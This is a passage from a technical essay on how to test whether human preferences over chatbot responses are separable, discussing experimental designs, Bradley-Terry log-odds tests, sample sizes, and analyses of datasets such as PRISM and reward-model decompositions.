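The second step catches ordinary failures as well as subtle ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked GPT-4 to write answers with planted errors. It sometimes left the errors out, so they read all the answers and edited them where necessary. Perceptions are harder to control. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward, found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual (a coefficient of 0.16) and responses with refusal language as less helpful (−0.12). These modest associations come from ordinary conversations and don't measure the effects of editing. But if our detailed answers also get higher accuracy ratings, an apparent preference for detail may be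 a preference for answers that look accurate.

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators which claims are false. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers rarely checked facts unless an error was glaring, and an annotator who believes the claim about the earthquake will treat the fabricated pair as accurate. The experiment would then find no dependence on accuracy, whatever the annotator's preferences. The drawback of adding a fact-check is that the experiment then measures what informed people want, which may not be what ordinary preference labels contain.

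It's also easy to leave out a combination needed to test separability. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a test of language models as judges, uses a version of each flawed answer padded to about twice its length with the core error kept, but doesn't pad the correct answer. This is a good way to check whether padding can make a judge favor a wrong answer. It can't show whether length matters more for wrong answers than for correct ones, because there is no padded correct answer.

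A pilot study should include more than two levels of an attribute such as length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions with the help of language model outputs of three lengths. When the output was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly with a medium-length output, compared with 25% with a short one and 31% with a long one. The study measured accuracy, not preferences, but an experiment with only short and long outputs would have missed most of the effect of length.

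### Does the preference reverse?

The first test compares how often annotators choose the detailed answer when both answers are accurate and when both are fabricated. Suppose they choose it 70% of the time for accurate answers. The figure for fabricated answers could then mean several things:

| Choose detail when both are fabricated | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 70% | No sign that the preference depends on accuracy |
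| 55% | A weaker preference, but most choices still favour detail |
| 50% | Indifference, an even split between annotators, or guessing |
| 30% | A reversal, since most choices now favour the vague answer |

Only the last row shows a reversal for the group, but individual preferences may also reverse in the others. Suppose the share of annotators choosing the more detailed answer falls from 70% when the answers are accurate to 55% when they are fabricated. If every annotator has a fixed preference in each case and always acts on it, at least 15% of annotators must prefer detail in accurate answers but not in fabricated ones. Their preferences are interdependent, even though the majority prefers detail in both cases. But the same shares could arise without any reversals if every annotator chose detail with a probability of 70% for accurate answers and 55% for fabricated ones.

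The repeated questions help separate these cases. A person who chooses the detailed answer with probability $p$ each time will give two different answers to a repeated question with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% when $p$ is 70%. People with fixed preferences would never change their answers. The less often annotators contradict themselves, the more likely it is that a fall from 70% to 55% reflects reversals in particular people.

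### Measuring consistency first

People quite often change their answer when asked the same question twice. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated a two-option question within one survey, with several similar questions in between. Most of their surveys used conjoint questions, in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, that vary in several attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Memory doesn't seem to distort the figure much, since none of the 9,472 respondents in earlier surveys of this design mentioned seeing a repeated question.

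A flip rate of 23% has more than one explanation. Everyone might have a fixed preference and pick the wrong option about 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is about 0.23. Or 46% of people might guess at random while the rest always give the same answer. Repeating several questions per person helps distinguish these cases, because in the second case the same people would account for all the flips.

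Jenke and King argue that much of the inconsistency is intrinsic to people and that better questions won't remove it. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, yet 45% of respondents mixed their votes. If annotators behave like this, choice probabilities of the kind Bradley-Terry assumes are a real feature of how people choose and not just a record of their mistakes.

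Dropping inconsistent annotators can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets in which the same people rated identical or similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was, and 16.7% of their ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

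This doesn't establish that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 never contradicts himself, so the link between severity and consistency may be partly mechanical. PluriHarms also has no exact repeats, only prompts with similar meanings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, and point out that consistency checks can't detect an annotator who always interprets "helpful" in the same unusual way.

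Still, the finding matters for any experiment on helpfulness and harm, because if inconsistent annotators also take a milder view of harm, dropping them could create or remove a reversal. Researchers should therefore measure consistency before they interpret the preferences, set any exclusion rule in advance, and report results with and without the exclusions.

### Does the preference change in strength?

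The second test uses the log-odds of a choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If the scores are also additive, the shared level of accuracy cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v(\text{detailed}) - v(\text{vague})$$

whether the answers are accurate or fabricated. A preference for detail of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and one of 45% to −0.20. The gap of 1.05 is an interaction that additive Bradley-Terry scores can't produce.

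Such a gap could mean that the scores aren't additive or that choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators would choose the detailed answer 90% of the time in both conditions if they paid attention, but find fabricated answers tedious and guess on a quarter of them. The figure for fabricated answers drops to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.39, although nobody's preference has changed. Guessing can't produce a reversal, because it moves a percentage towards 50% but never past it. The possibility of unequal guessing is one reason to compare flip rates in the two conditions as well as overall.

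The other pairs of answers allow a separate check on the Bradley-Terry model. Four answers form six pairs, and the model has to fit all six percentages with three score differences, so the percentages must satisfy three relations. For example, the log-odds of "detailed and accurate" over "vague and fabricated" must equal the log-odds of "detailed and accurate" over "vague and accurate" plus those of "vague and accurate" over "vague and fabricated". Additivity adds a fourth relation, that the log-odds of preferring the detailed answer are the same whether both answers are accurate or both are fabricated. If the first three relations hold and the fourth fails, the additivity assumption is probably wrong. The check is weak when nearly everyone rejects the fabricated answer, because 97% and 99% are hard to distinguish in a small sample but correspond to log-odds of 3.5 and 4.6.

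### Double cancellation with nine answers

The third test needs three levels of each dimension, so there are nine answers to every prompt. Take helpfulness and honesty, and suppose the first test has shown that people want more of each at every level of the other. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but only three of them are needed for the double cancellation test:

| | More honest answer | More helpful answer |
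|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | Low helpfulness, medium honesty | Medium helpfulness, low honesty |
| **Pair 2** | Medium helpfulness, high honesty | High helpfulness, medium honesty |
| **Pair 3** | Low helpfulness, high honesty | High helpfulness, low honesty |

Double cancellation requires that an annotator who chooses the more honest answer in the first two pairs also choose it in the third, and the same holds for the more helpful answer. Two of the eight possible response patterns violate this rule, so an annotator who guesses at random will violate it a quarter of the time.

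For a less extreme case, suppose an annotator with additive preferences picks the wrong answer with probability $e$ in each pair, independently. Errors then produce one of the two forbidden patterns with probability $e(1-e)$, whichever additive preferences the annotator has. This is half the flip rate of $2e(1-e)$ on repeated questions. At Jenke and King's flip rate of 23%, we should expect about 11.5% of annotators to violate double cancellation even if all of them have additive preferences. This is a rough estimate, since people make more errors when two answers are close.

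Additive Bradley-Terry scores make a sharper prediction, that the log-odds for the third pair equal the sum of the log-odds for the first two. If 60% choose the more honest answer in the first pair and 65% in the second, 74% should choose it in the third. Double cancellation only requires at least 50%.

Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, described an early experiment of this kind. The subjects played employers choosing between pairs of job candidates. There were 16 candidates, one for each combination of four levels of intelligence and four levels of ability to handle people, which made 120 pairs. In 84 of these, one candidate is at least as good on both counts, so we learn little from the choice. The other 36 choices test additivity, except those that follow from earlier choices by transitivity. Adams and Fagot suggested that regular departures from the theory are a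 reason to revise it and that random ones may reflect limits in people's ability to tell candidates apart, but they saw "no way of giving rigid criteria" for deciding between the two.

With many judgments per pair, we can use choice frequencies to test whether a violation could be due to chance. We find the best-fitting percentages that obey the order constraint and measure how much worse they fit than the observed ones. Suppose we collect 100 judgments on each of three pairs, and they favour the more honest answer 60%, 62% and 42% of the time. These majorities violate double cancellation. The best-fitting percentages that satisfy it keep the first two figures and change the third to 50%, which raises twice the negative log-likelihood by 2.57. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an increase of 2.71, so we can't rule out chance. In effect, a violation of double cancellation counts only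 if each of the three majorities is statistically significant on its own, and a reversal counts only if both of its majorities are.

Majority choices may violate double cancellation even when no individual annotator's choices do. Suppose a third of annotators choose the more honest answer only in pair 1, a third only in pair 2, and a third in all three pairs. Each of these patterns fits an additive score, but the more honest answer wins the first two pairs by two to one and loses the third by two to one. The double cancellation test therefore has to use each annotator's own choices. The reversal test is safer because, with random assignment, the two groups of judgments differ only by chance unless some people's choices depend on accuracy.

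### How many judgments the tests need

A change in strength is much cheaper to detect than a reversal. To distinguish a preference of 70% from one of 45% with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.45 \times 0.55)}{(0.7 - 0.45)^2} \approx 58$$

independent judgments. But 58 judgments don't establish that the preference has reversed. If 26 of the 58 judgments of fabricated answers favour detail, the share is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 58%. Annotators could still prefer detail in fabricated answers, only less often. To show that 45% lies below 50% with a one-sided test at the same level and power, we need

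$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 616$$

The cost depends on how far the reversed preference is from an even split:

| True preference for detail in fabricated answers | Judgments needed to show it is below 50% |
|---|---|
| 45% | 616 |
| 40% | 153 |
| 35% | 67 |
| 30% | 37 |

A small study is therefore enough to detect a strong reversal, or to rule one out if it finds none. It can't rule out weaker dependence. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 350 judgments per condition, so 58 would usually miss a difference of that size.

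These figures assume independent judgments. If each annotator gives ten judgments in a condition, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 58 to about 110 and from 616 to about 1,170. Judgments of the same prompt are also correlated, so asking 600 people about the bridge prompt would mainly give us a precise estimate for that prompt.

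Inconsistent answers further increase the number of judgments needed. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reran eight published conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random noise, which biases the results. If 45% of people have a fixed preference for detail in fabricated answers, but everyone chooses against their own preference 13% of the time, about 46.3% will choose the detailed answer. Showing that this share is below 50% takes about 1,140 judgments, compared with 616 if people made no such errors. Repeating questions in a pilot can reveal the inconsistency before the full experiment.

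Experiments can also reduce measurement error by averaging across many questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this with survey questions about the same broad issue and found that much of the apparent instability in voters' opinions came from error in individual questions. Similarly, an annotator who judges twenty accurate and twenty fabricated pairs reveals his preferences much more reliably than one who judges one of each.

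### What experiments on people have found

Health economists have tested preferential independence because it underlies quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which value a course of health by adding up the quality of each year. Preferential independence means that if two courses have the same health in some year, changing that shared level doesn't alter which one a person prefers. Treadwell (1998), in *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, gave 98 subjects choices between 30-year courses of health and found that independence held in all 27 tests. It also mostly held in 15 further tests that he designed to be more sensitive to violations.

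Later tests by Martin Filko at Erasmus University Rotterdam supported the QALY model for people in aggregate, but less convincingly for individuals. We would expect this if individual departures from additivity partly cancel out, which is a reason not to treat a group average that looks additive as evidence about each annotator.

Research on political opinions points the other way. Political scientists call interdependent preferences "nonseparable", as when someone supports a new programme only if taxes don't rise. Dean Lacy's *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001) reports a telephone survey of randomly selected residents of Franklin County, Ohio, in which much of the public had such preferences on a wide range of issues. His *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) describes two experiments in which these preferences,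 but not political knowledge, partisanship or ideology, explained why people's answers changed with question order.

Lacy's result makes repeated questions harder to interpret, because an annotator's answer can change through interdependence instead of carelessness. If an annotator sees a pair of responses without a fact-check and later sees it again with one, he may have a good reason to change his mind. So the repeated question has to keep the other dimensions at the same levels and give the annotator the same information about them.

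We can't infer from these studies whether preferences over chatbot responses are separable. Health in one year can be good or bad regardless of health in the next, but the detail in an answer elaborates on claims that are true or false, so its value seems more likely to depend on the answer's accuracy. This is a guess that still needs to be tested by experiment.

### The closest experiment on model responses

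No published experiment appears to cross two dimensions of model responses and test people's preferences over them for separability. Wu and Aji come closest. For each of 40 general questions, they wrote answers with different kinds of error, each in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. There were 12 kinds of answer in all, and pairing them in both orders for every question gave 5,280 comparisons. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them, and a team of 20 experts judged 200 of them.

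Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Differences in Elo are therefore log-odds in another unit, so we can use the published ratings for a rough version of the second test. The table shows how many points the longer answer gains over the shorter one at each level of factual error.

| Factual errors | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
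|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor | 72 | 173 | 427 | 268 |
| Several minor | 80 | 151 | 355 | 291 |
| Several major | 88 | 60 | 151 | 197 |

The longer answer has the higher rating in every row, so no judge's preference reverses. But GPT-4's preference is weaker when the answers have major errors. Its ratings imply that it would choose the longer answer about 70% of the time in that case, compared with about 90% when both answers are correct. The experts' figures also fall, but each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so the drop could easily be chance.

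The crowdworkers' gaps are small everywhere, which could mean additive preferences or noise. Their choices agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08), and Wu and Aji don't report how often the same person made the same choice twice. Length is also an imperfect stand-in for detail. The short and long answers with several errors both contained about three, so errors took up more of the short answers and may have made them look worse for a reason other than length.

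GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other much more (0.51) than either did with people (0.14 at most). Collecting 600 judgments per condition from a language model would be cheap, but they would describe the model's preferences rather than people's. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a conjoint task with smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and shuffled the order of the options. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward regardless of the size of the later one, which people don't do. GPT-4 responded to the size of the reward but was still much less patient than people. Newer models may come closer to human choices, but checking this would require human judgments of the same pairs.

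## Testing separability in existing preference data

Public datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and testing them costs much less than writing new responses and paying people to judge them. The usual method is regression, which needs a score for each response on each dimension, or a proxy for that score from the text. But nobody controlled which combinations of qualities the annotators saw.

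### Regression with interaction terms

Suppose annotators have compared responses A and B, and each response has a score $d$ for detail and a score $a$ for accuracy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_d\,(d_A - d_B) + \beta_a\,(a_A - a_B)$$

and logistic regression finds the weights $\beta_d$ and $\beta_a$ that fit the choices best. To let the value of detail depend on accuracy, we add the term

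$$\gamma\,(d_A a_A - d_B a_B)$$

This is the difference between two products, $d_A a_A - d_B a_B$. The product of the two differences, $(d_A - d_B)(a_A - a_B)$, can't replace it because that product stays the same when A and B swap places, whereas the log-odds must change sign. That product is also zero whenever the two answers are equally accurate, and those pairs best show whether accuracy affects the preference for detail.

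When both responses have accuracy $a$, an extra point of detail changes the log-odds by $\beta_d + \gamma a$. Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 4, $\beta_d$ is −0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.4. The effect of detail rises from −0.5 at the bottom of the scale to 1.1 at the top, so the preference reverses. If $\beta_d$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.15, the effect rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and there is no reversal. A significant $\gamma$ is therefore not enough to show interdependence. We have to estimate the effect of detail, with its margin of error, at the accuracy levels that occur in the data.

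In a large dataset, even a tiny $\gamma$ can be statistically significant, and the researcher has to guess which products of scores to include. Held-out prediction helps with both problems. We fit the additive model, the model with interaction terms, and a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees that can combine the scores in almost any way. We then compare their predictions on prompts not used for fitting.

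| Result on held-out prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No model clearly beats the additive one | Little dependence between these scores, or too little data to detect it |
| Interaction terms help, and the flexible model adds nothing more | The effect of one dimension changes with another |
| Only the flexible model helps | Curved effects, interactions we left out, or a mixture of annotators |

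The flexible model should use only the dimension scores. If it also uses the text, it can improve by picking up qualities nobody scored, which is no evidence about how the scored ones combine. Accuracy can also be too crude a measure, since it measures only which response a model ranks higher. Where the true figure is 90%, a model that predicts 60% is as accurate as one that predicts 90%, but it has a higher Bradley-Terry loss.

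A curved effect of one rating can look like an interaction between two, even though an additive score can include curved effects. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so their product is close to the square of either rating. A regression that allows only linear effects will use the product to fit the curve, and $\gamma$ will differ from zero even if the ratings don't interact. Giving each level of each rating its own coefficient before adding any products avoids this.

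### What the scores and responses need

The test assumes that each score measures the level of one dimension and is not affected by the rater's opinion of the whole response, because such a halo effect can hide interdependence. Random errors in the scores also make interactions especially hard to find. If 70% of the variance in each of two uncorrelated ratings is real and the rest is noise, only 49% of the variance in their product is real (0.7 × 0.7, with both ratings measured from their means). The estimate of $\gamma$ then shrinks to about half its true size.

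The responses also have to differ in the attributes being tested. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If every pair contains two secular responses or two traditional ones, the labels can't show which kind people prefer. The way developers generate responses therefore limits which preferences can be tested. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses were drawn independently from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse responses, which differed more in content.

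Estimating an interaction requires more variation in the data than estimating a single preference. Detail has to vary among both the accurate answers and the fabricated ones. If nearly all the fabricated answers are short, the regression extrapolates from the accurate ones, so its estimate for detailed fabrications is unreliable.

Finally, an unmeasured quality can produce an interaction. Suppose the answers that are both detailed and accurate came mostly from a strong language model that also writes well. Annotators who like good writing will favour that combination even if they don't care about detail. Adding each response's source model to the regression removes part of this problem, though writing quality can also vary between one model's answers.

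### When annotators weigh different things

Pooling annotators can make dimensions appear to interact. Suppose half the annotators consider only helpfulness and the other half consider only harmlessness. Each response is either good (1) or bad (0) on each dimension, and every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 4 on the dimension they consider.

| Response A compared with B | Helpfulness annotators choose A | Harmlessness annotators choose A | All annotators |
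|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful, equally harmless | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Equally helpful, more harmless | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Better on both | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A 74% preference corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. If the log-odds were additive, a response better on both dimensions would have log-odds of 2.10 and win 89% of the time. It actually wins 98%. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness reinforce each other, although the two don't interact in any individual annotator's preferences.

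Comparing responses that match on one dimension gives the correct result. The more helpful response wins 74% of the time whether both responses are harmless or both are harmful.

The regression's estimate of $\gamma$ depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If every pair compares a response with a reference that is bad on both dimensions, the estimate is 4.00 − 2.10 = 1.90. If the reference is good on both, the estimate for the same annotators is −1.90. If all six pairs of the four possible responses are equally common, the distortions cancel and the estimate is zero. But the additive model still fits badly, predicting about 77% and 92% where the true figures are 74% and 98%. A flexible model that takes both responses as input together could learn the true figures and beat the additive model on held-out data, even though everyone's preferences are separable.

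The check on the Bradley-Terry model from the factorial experiment would expose the problem. Improving one dimension at a time, it takes two steps to get from a response that is bad on both to one that is good on both, and each step has log-odds of 1.05. Under any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, the direct comparison would have log-odds of 2.10. The observed value is 4.00, so no single reward, additive or not, fits these pooled choices.

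The remedy is to collect repeated judgments from each annotator and let the weights differ between people. For annotator $j$, the model becomes

$$\ln\frac{P_j(A \succ B)}{P_j(B \succ A)} = \sum_i (\beta_i + b_{ij})\,\big(x_i(A) - x_i(B)\big) + \text{interaction terms}$$

where $x_i$ is the score on dimension $i$, $\beta_i$ is the average weight and $b_{ij}$ is the annotator's departure from it. Researchers usually assume that the $b_{ij}$ follow a normal distribution and estimate its spread, so they don't need an accurate weight for each person. In the example, weights of 4 and 0 fit every helpfulness annotator exactly, and weights of 0 and 4 fit everyone else, which leaves nothing for an interaction term to explain. A normal distribution only approximates a population split into two camps, so groups of annotators with separate weights would fit better here.

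One judgment per annotator isn't enough, because a 74% preference for A looks the same whether everyone chooses A 74% of the time or half choose it 98% of the time and the other half choose at random. If each annotator judges two pairs that differ only in helpfulness, the mixed group will choose the more helpful response both times in 61% of cases, compared with 55% if all the annotators were alike. Distributional preference learning can signal that a hidden mixture exists, but it does not distinguish disagreement between people from a change in one person's weights.

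Annotators may differ in how one attribute affects their preference for another, as well as in the weight they give each attribute. If half want detail only in accurate answers and half want it only in inaccurate ones, the average $\gamma$ could be zero. Detecting this requires a model whose interaction term varies by annotator, and many more judgments from each person.

### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

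PRISM suits this kind of analysis because it records who gave each rating. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants completed a survey on their background and preferences, then talked to language models and rated the responses.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu analysed 29,347 responses from the dataset, rated by 1,396 participants. In the survey, participants had rated the importance of seven attributes on a scale, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

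Their basic regression is additive and predicts each rating from 12 text features that a computer can measure, the model's identity, and the answer's position on the screen. It compares only answers within one conversation, which removes differences between prompts and between generous and strict raters. Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points for each standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and the language of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14.

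Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether people who consider an attribute important also reward it more. They measured each attribute in three ways:

| Measure | How they built it | Effect of stated priority |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One text feature for each attribute, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions of the attribute | 0.33 |
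| Aggregate profile | Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The effect is the average change in an attribute's weight, in rating points, when a participant's stated priority for it rises by one standard deviation. The gap between the profiles and the text proxies is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the composites do not differ clearly from either. The profile result also depends on matching attributes correctly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu separately estimated the profiles' effect at 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute.

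The text proxies alone would have suggested that people's priorities are unrelated to their ratings. A test for interactions could also miss a real effect if the proxies don't capture what participants perceive. The proxy for safety, for example, counted phrases such as "be careful", but participants did not see answers with more of these phrases as safer (an association of −0.01). If a regression found no interaction between that count and a measure of helpfulness, the result would tell us little about how people combine safety and helpfulness.

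The profiles would be a poor replacement because they give every answer from one model the same score. The average correlation between any two of the seven is also 0.92 across the 21 models, which brings back variance inflation.

#### Weights that change with the conversation

Participants had three types of conversation: unguided, about their own values, or about a controversial topic. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) had earlier fitted one model to all the PRISM conversations and a separate one to each type. Separate models let every weight differ, but a researcher still needs to test whether the differences are larger than expected by chance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this with interaction terms for five features, using unguided conversations with prompts of average length as the baseline.

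The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in controversial conversations and 0.96 points higher in those about values. It also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. In controversial conversations, the weight on relevance to the prompt was 1.43 points lower, and the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller. The weight on lists and headings did not change detectably. Six of the 15 interactions are significant at the 5% level. Four remain significant after dividing the threshold by 15 to correct for the number of tests, but the smaller penalty for refusals does not.

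These results are good evidence that feature weights depend on the request. They don't show that preferences over the features are interdependent, because the type of conversation is a property of the prompt, which all the answers share. The weights grow and shrink, but the results don't show preferences reversing. A scalar reward model can represent such changes because it receives the prompt as well as the response, though a formula with the same weights for every prompt could not. Some reward models adjust the weights on separate scores to fit the prompt.

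Chen, Zheng and Zhu's comparison of prediction methods gives indirect evidence about separability, though they did not test it directly by multiplying one response feature by another. A linear model of ratings ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and a linear model trained on pairs did 0.35 percentage points better. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, improved on the linear pairwise model by a further 0.76 points (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10).

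The gain of 0.76 points comes from using a more flexible model with the same inputs, so it includes curved effects as well as any interactions that the trees found. Curved effects are compatible with separability. For instance, people might prefer longer answers only up to a certain length. An additive model with a free curve for each feature would have shown how much of the gain came from curves. The gain is small either way, but accuracy can stay the same when the strength of a preference changes, and interactions between poorly measured attributes may not show up at all.

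#### Weights that differ between people

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also fitted weights that vary between participants and found reliable differences for five of the 12 features. The differences were largest for length, where the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17 (in units of each person's spread of ratings). If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal.

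Identifying those participants is much harder. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations show that we should expect a correlation this low with a median of six conversations per person, even if the differences between people are real. Information about individuals improved held-out accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A researcher could therefore use data like PRISM to allow for a mixture of annotators in a test of separability, but not to decide whether a particular annotator's preferences are separable.

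Asking people about concrete features may reveal more than asking about abstract ones. Participants who had requested shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Their relative priorities over the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

### Features discovered in the text

Most preference datasets have no scores for separate dimensions. Movva and colleagues therefore extract features from the responses themselves, in three steps:

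1. They convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with an average of four active for any pair.
2. A language model describes each feature in words after comparing pairs in which it is strong. Another language model applies the description to new pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results match its activity better than chance would predict.
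3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features predicted annotators' choices with an average score of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

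The results include preferences that a developer might not want. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and Movva and colleagues found that annotators often chose unsafe answers over correct refusals. Reversing the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a set of safety comparisons from 8.9% to 46.2%, without lowering its overall performance.

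Some preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. The datasets have different annotators, prompts and instructions, and a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a reply to a request for medical advice. The reversal therefore isn't evidence that anyone's liking for jokes depends on another quality of the response.

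A feature the autoencoder discovers isn't necessarily a separable preference. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct differences between texts without using the annotators' choices, so its training doesn't favor dimensions that people value independently. The regression then estimates one average effect for each feature. An effect near zero could mean that people don't care about the feature, or that they want it in some responses and dislike it in others.

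An average can hide how a preference depends on the prompt. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The same annotators might welcome it in an answer about reducing household waste. A reward model that learned a general dislike of sustainability from these labels would misrepresent the annotators' preferences.

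Subtracting the embeddings can also remove the information that a test of separability needs. If detail and accuracy each add a fixed amount to an embedding, the difference between a detailed and a vague answer is the same whether both are accurate or both are fabricated. A model that uses only the difference must then make the same prediction for both pairs. Real embeddings may not add up this exactly, but a better test would keep the features of each response as well as the difference between them.

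Movva and colleagues also let weights vary between annotators in Community Alignment. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this feature from up to 16 conversations improved predictions by as much as 1.1%. People can disagree about format even if each person's preferences are separable, so this analysis shows how preferences differ between people but doesn't test for interdependence.

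### Orthogonal components

Another approach changes the last step of a reward model. This step typically computes the reward, $w \cdot \phi$, as a weighted sum of internal features, $\phi$, using a single list of weights, $w$. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that list with many.

The method computes the difference $z$ between the features of the chosen and rejected responses for each of about 550,000 comparisons. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward. To adapt to a new user, the method gives more weight to the directions that better predict a few of that user's comparisons.

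An ordinary reward built on a 2-billion-parameter model was 71.4% accurate on a test set with five categories, such as humour and scientific rigour. The decomposed reward was 90.0% accurate after adapting to five examples from each category. But random directions adapted in the same way reached 84.8%, so adapting to the category accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement. With a larger model, the ordinary reward reached 84.4% and the decomposed reward 93.1%, while random directions reached 82.3% or 87.5%, depending on how Luo and colleagues drew them.

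The components do not correspond neatly to human values. In the smaller model, one component scored best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each component means. People's choices hardly affect the components directly, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves its variance in every direction unchanged, apart from a correction for the average. The analysis mainly finds how responses differ in the reward model's features. People's choices affect the results through that model's training and the adaptation to each user.

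More importantly, components at right angles can add up to an interdependent preference. Suppose a reward model has three internal features: detail, accuracy and the product of the two. Each of the first two is 1 when the quality is present and −1 when it is absent. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the three features are uncorrelated. Now let the reward be twice the accuracy feature plus the product:

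| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and accurate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Vague and accurate | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Vague and fabricated | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Detailed and fabricated | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

This is the ranking of the rater who wants detail only in accurate answers. The reward is a sum of uncorrelated components, but the preference for detail still reverses between accurate and inaccurate answers because one component contains the interaction. A sum of components is evidence of separability only if each component measures one of the dimensions in question and nothing else.

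### Feature imprints in reward models

Regression can also describe what a reward model has learned. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in HH-RLHF for the presence or absence of 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then regressed the reward model's scores on these labels:

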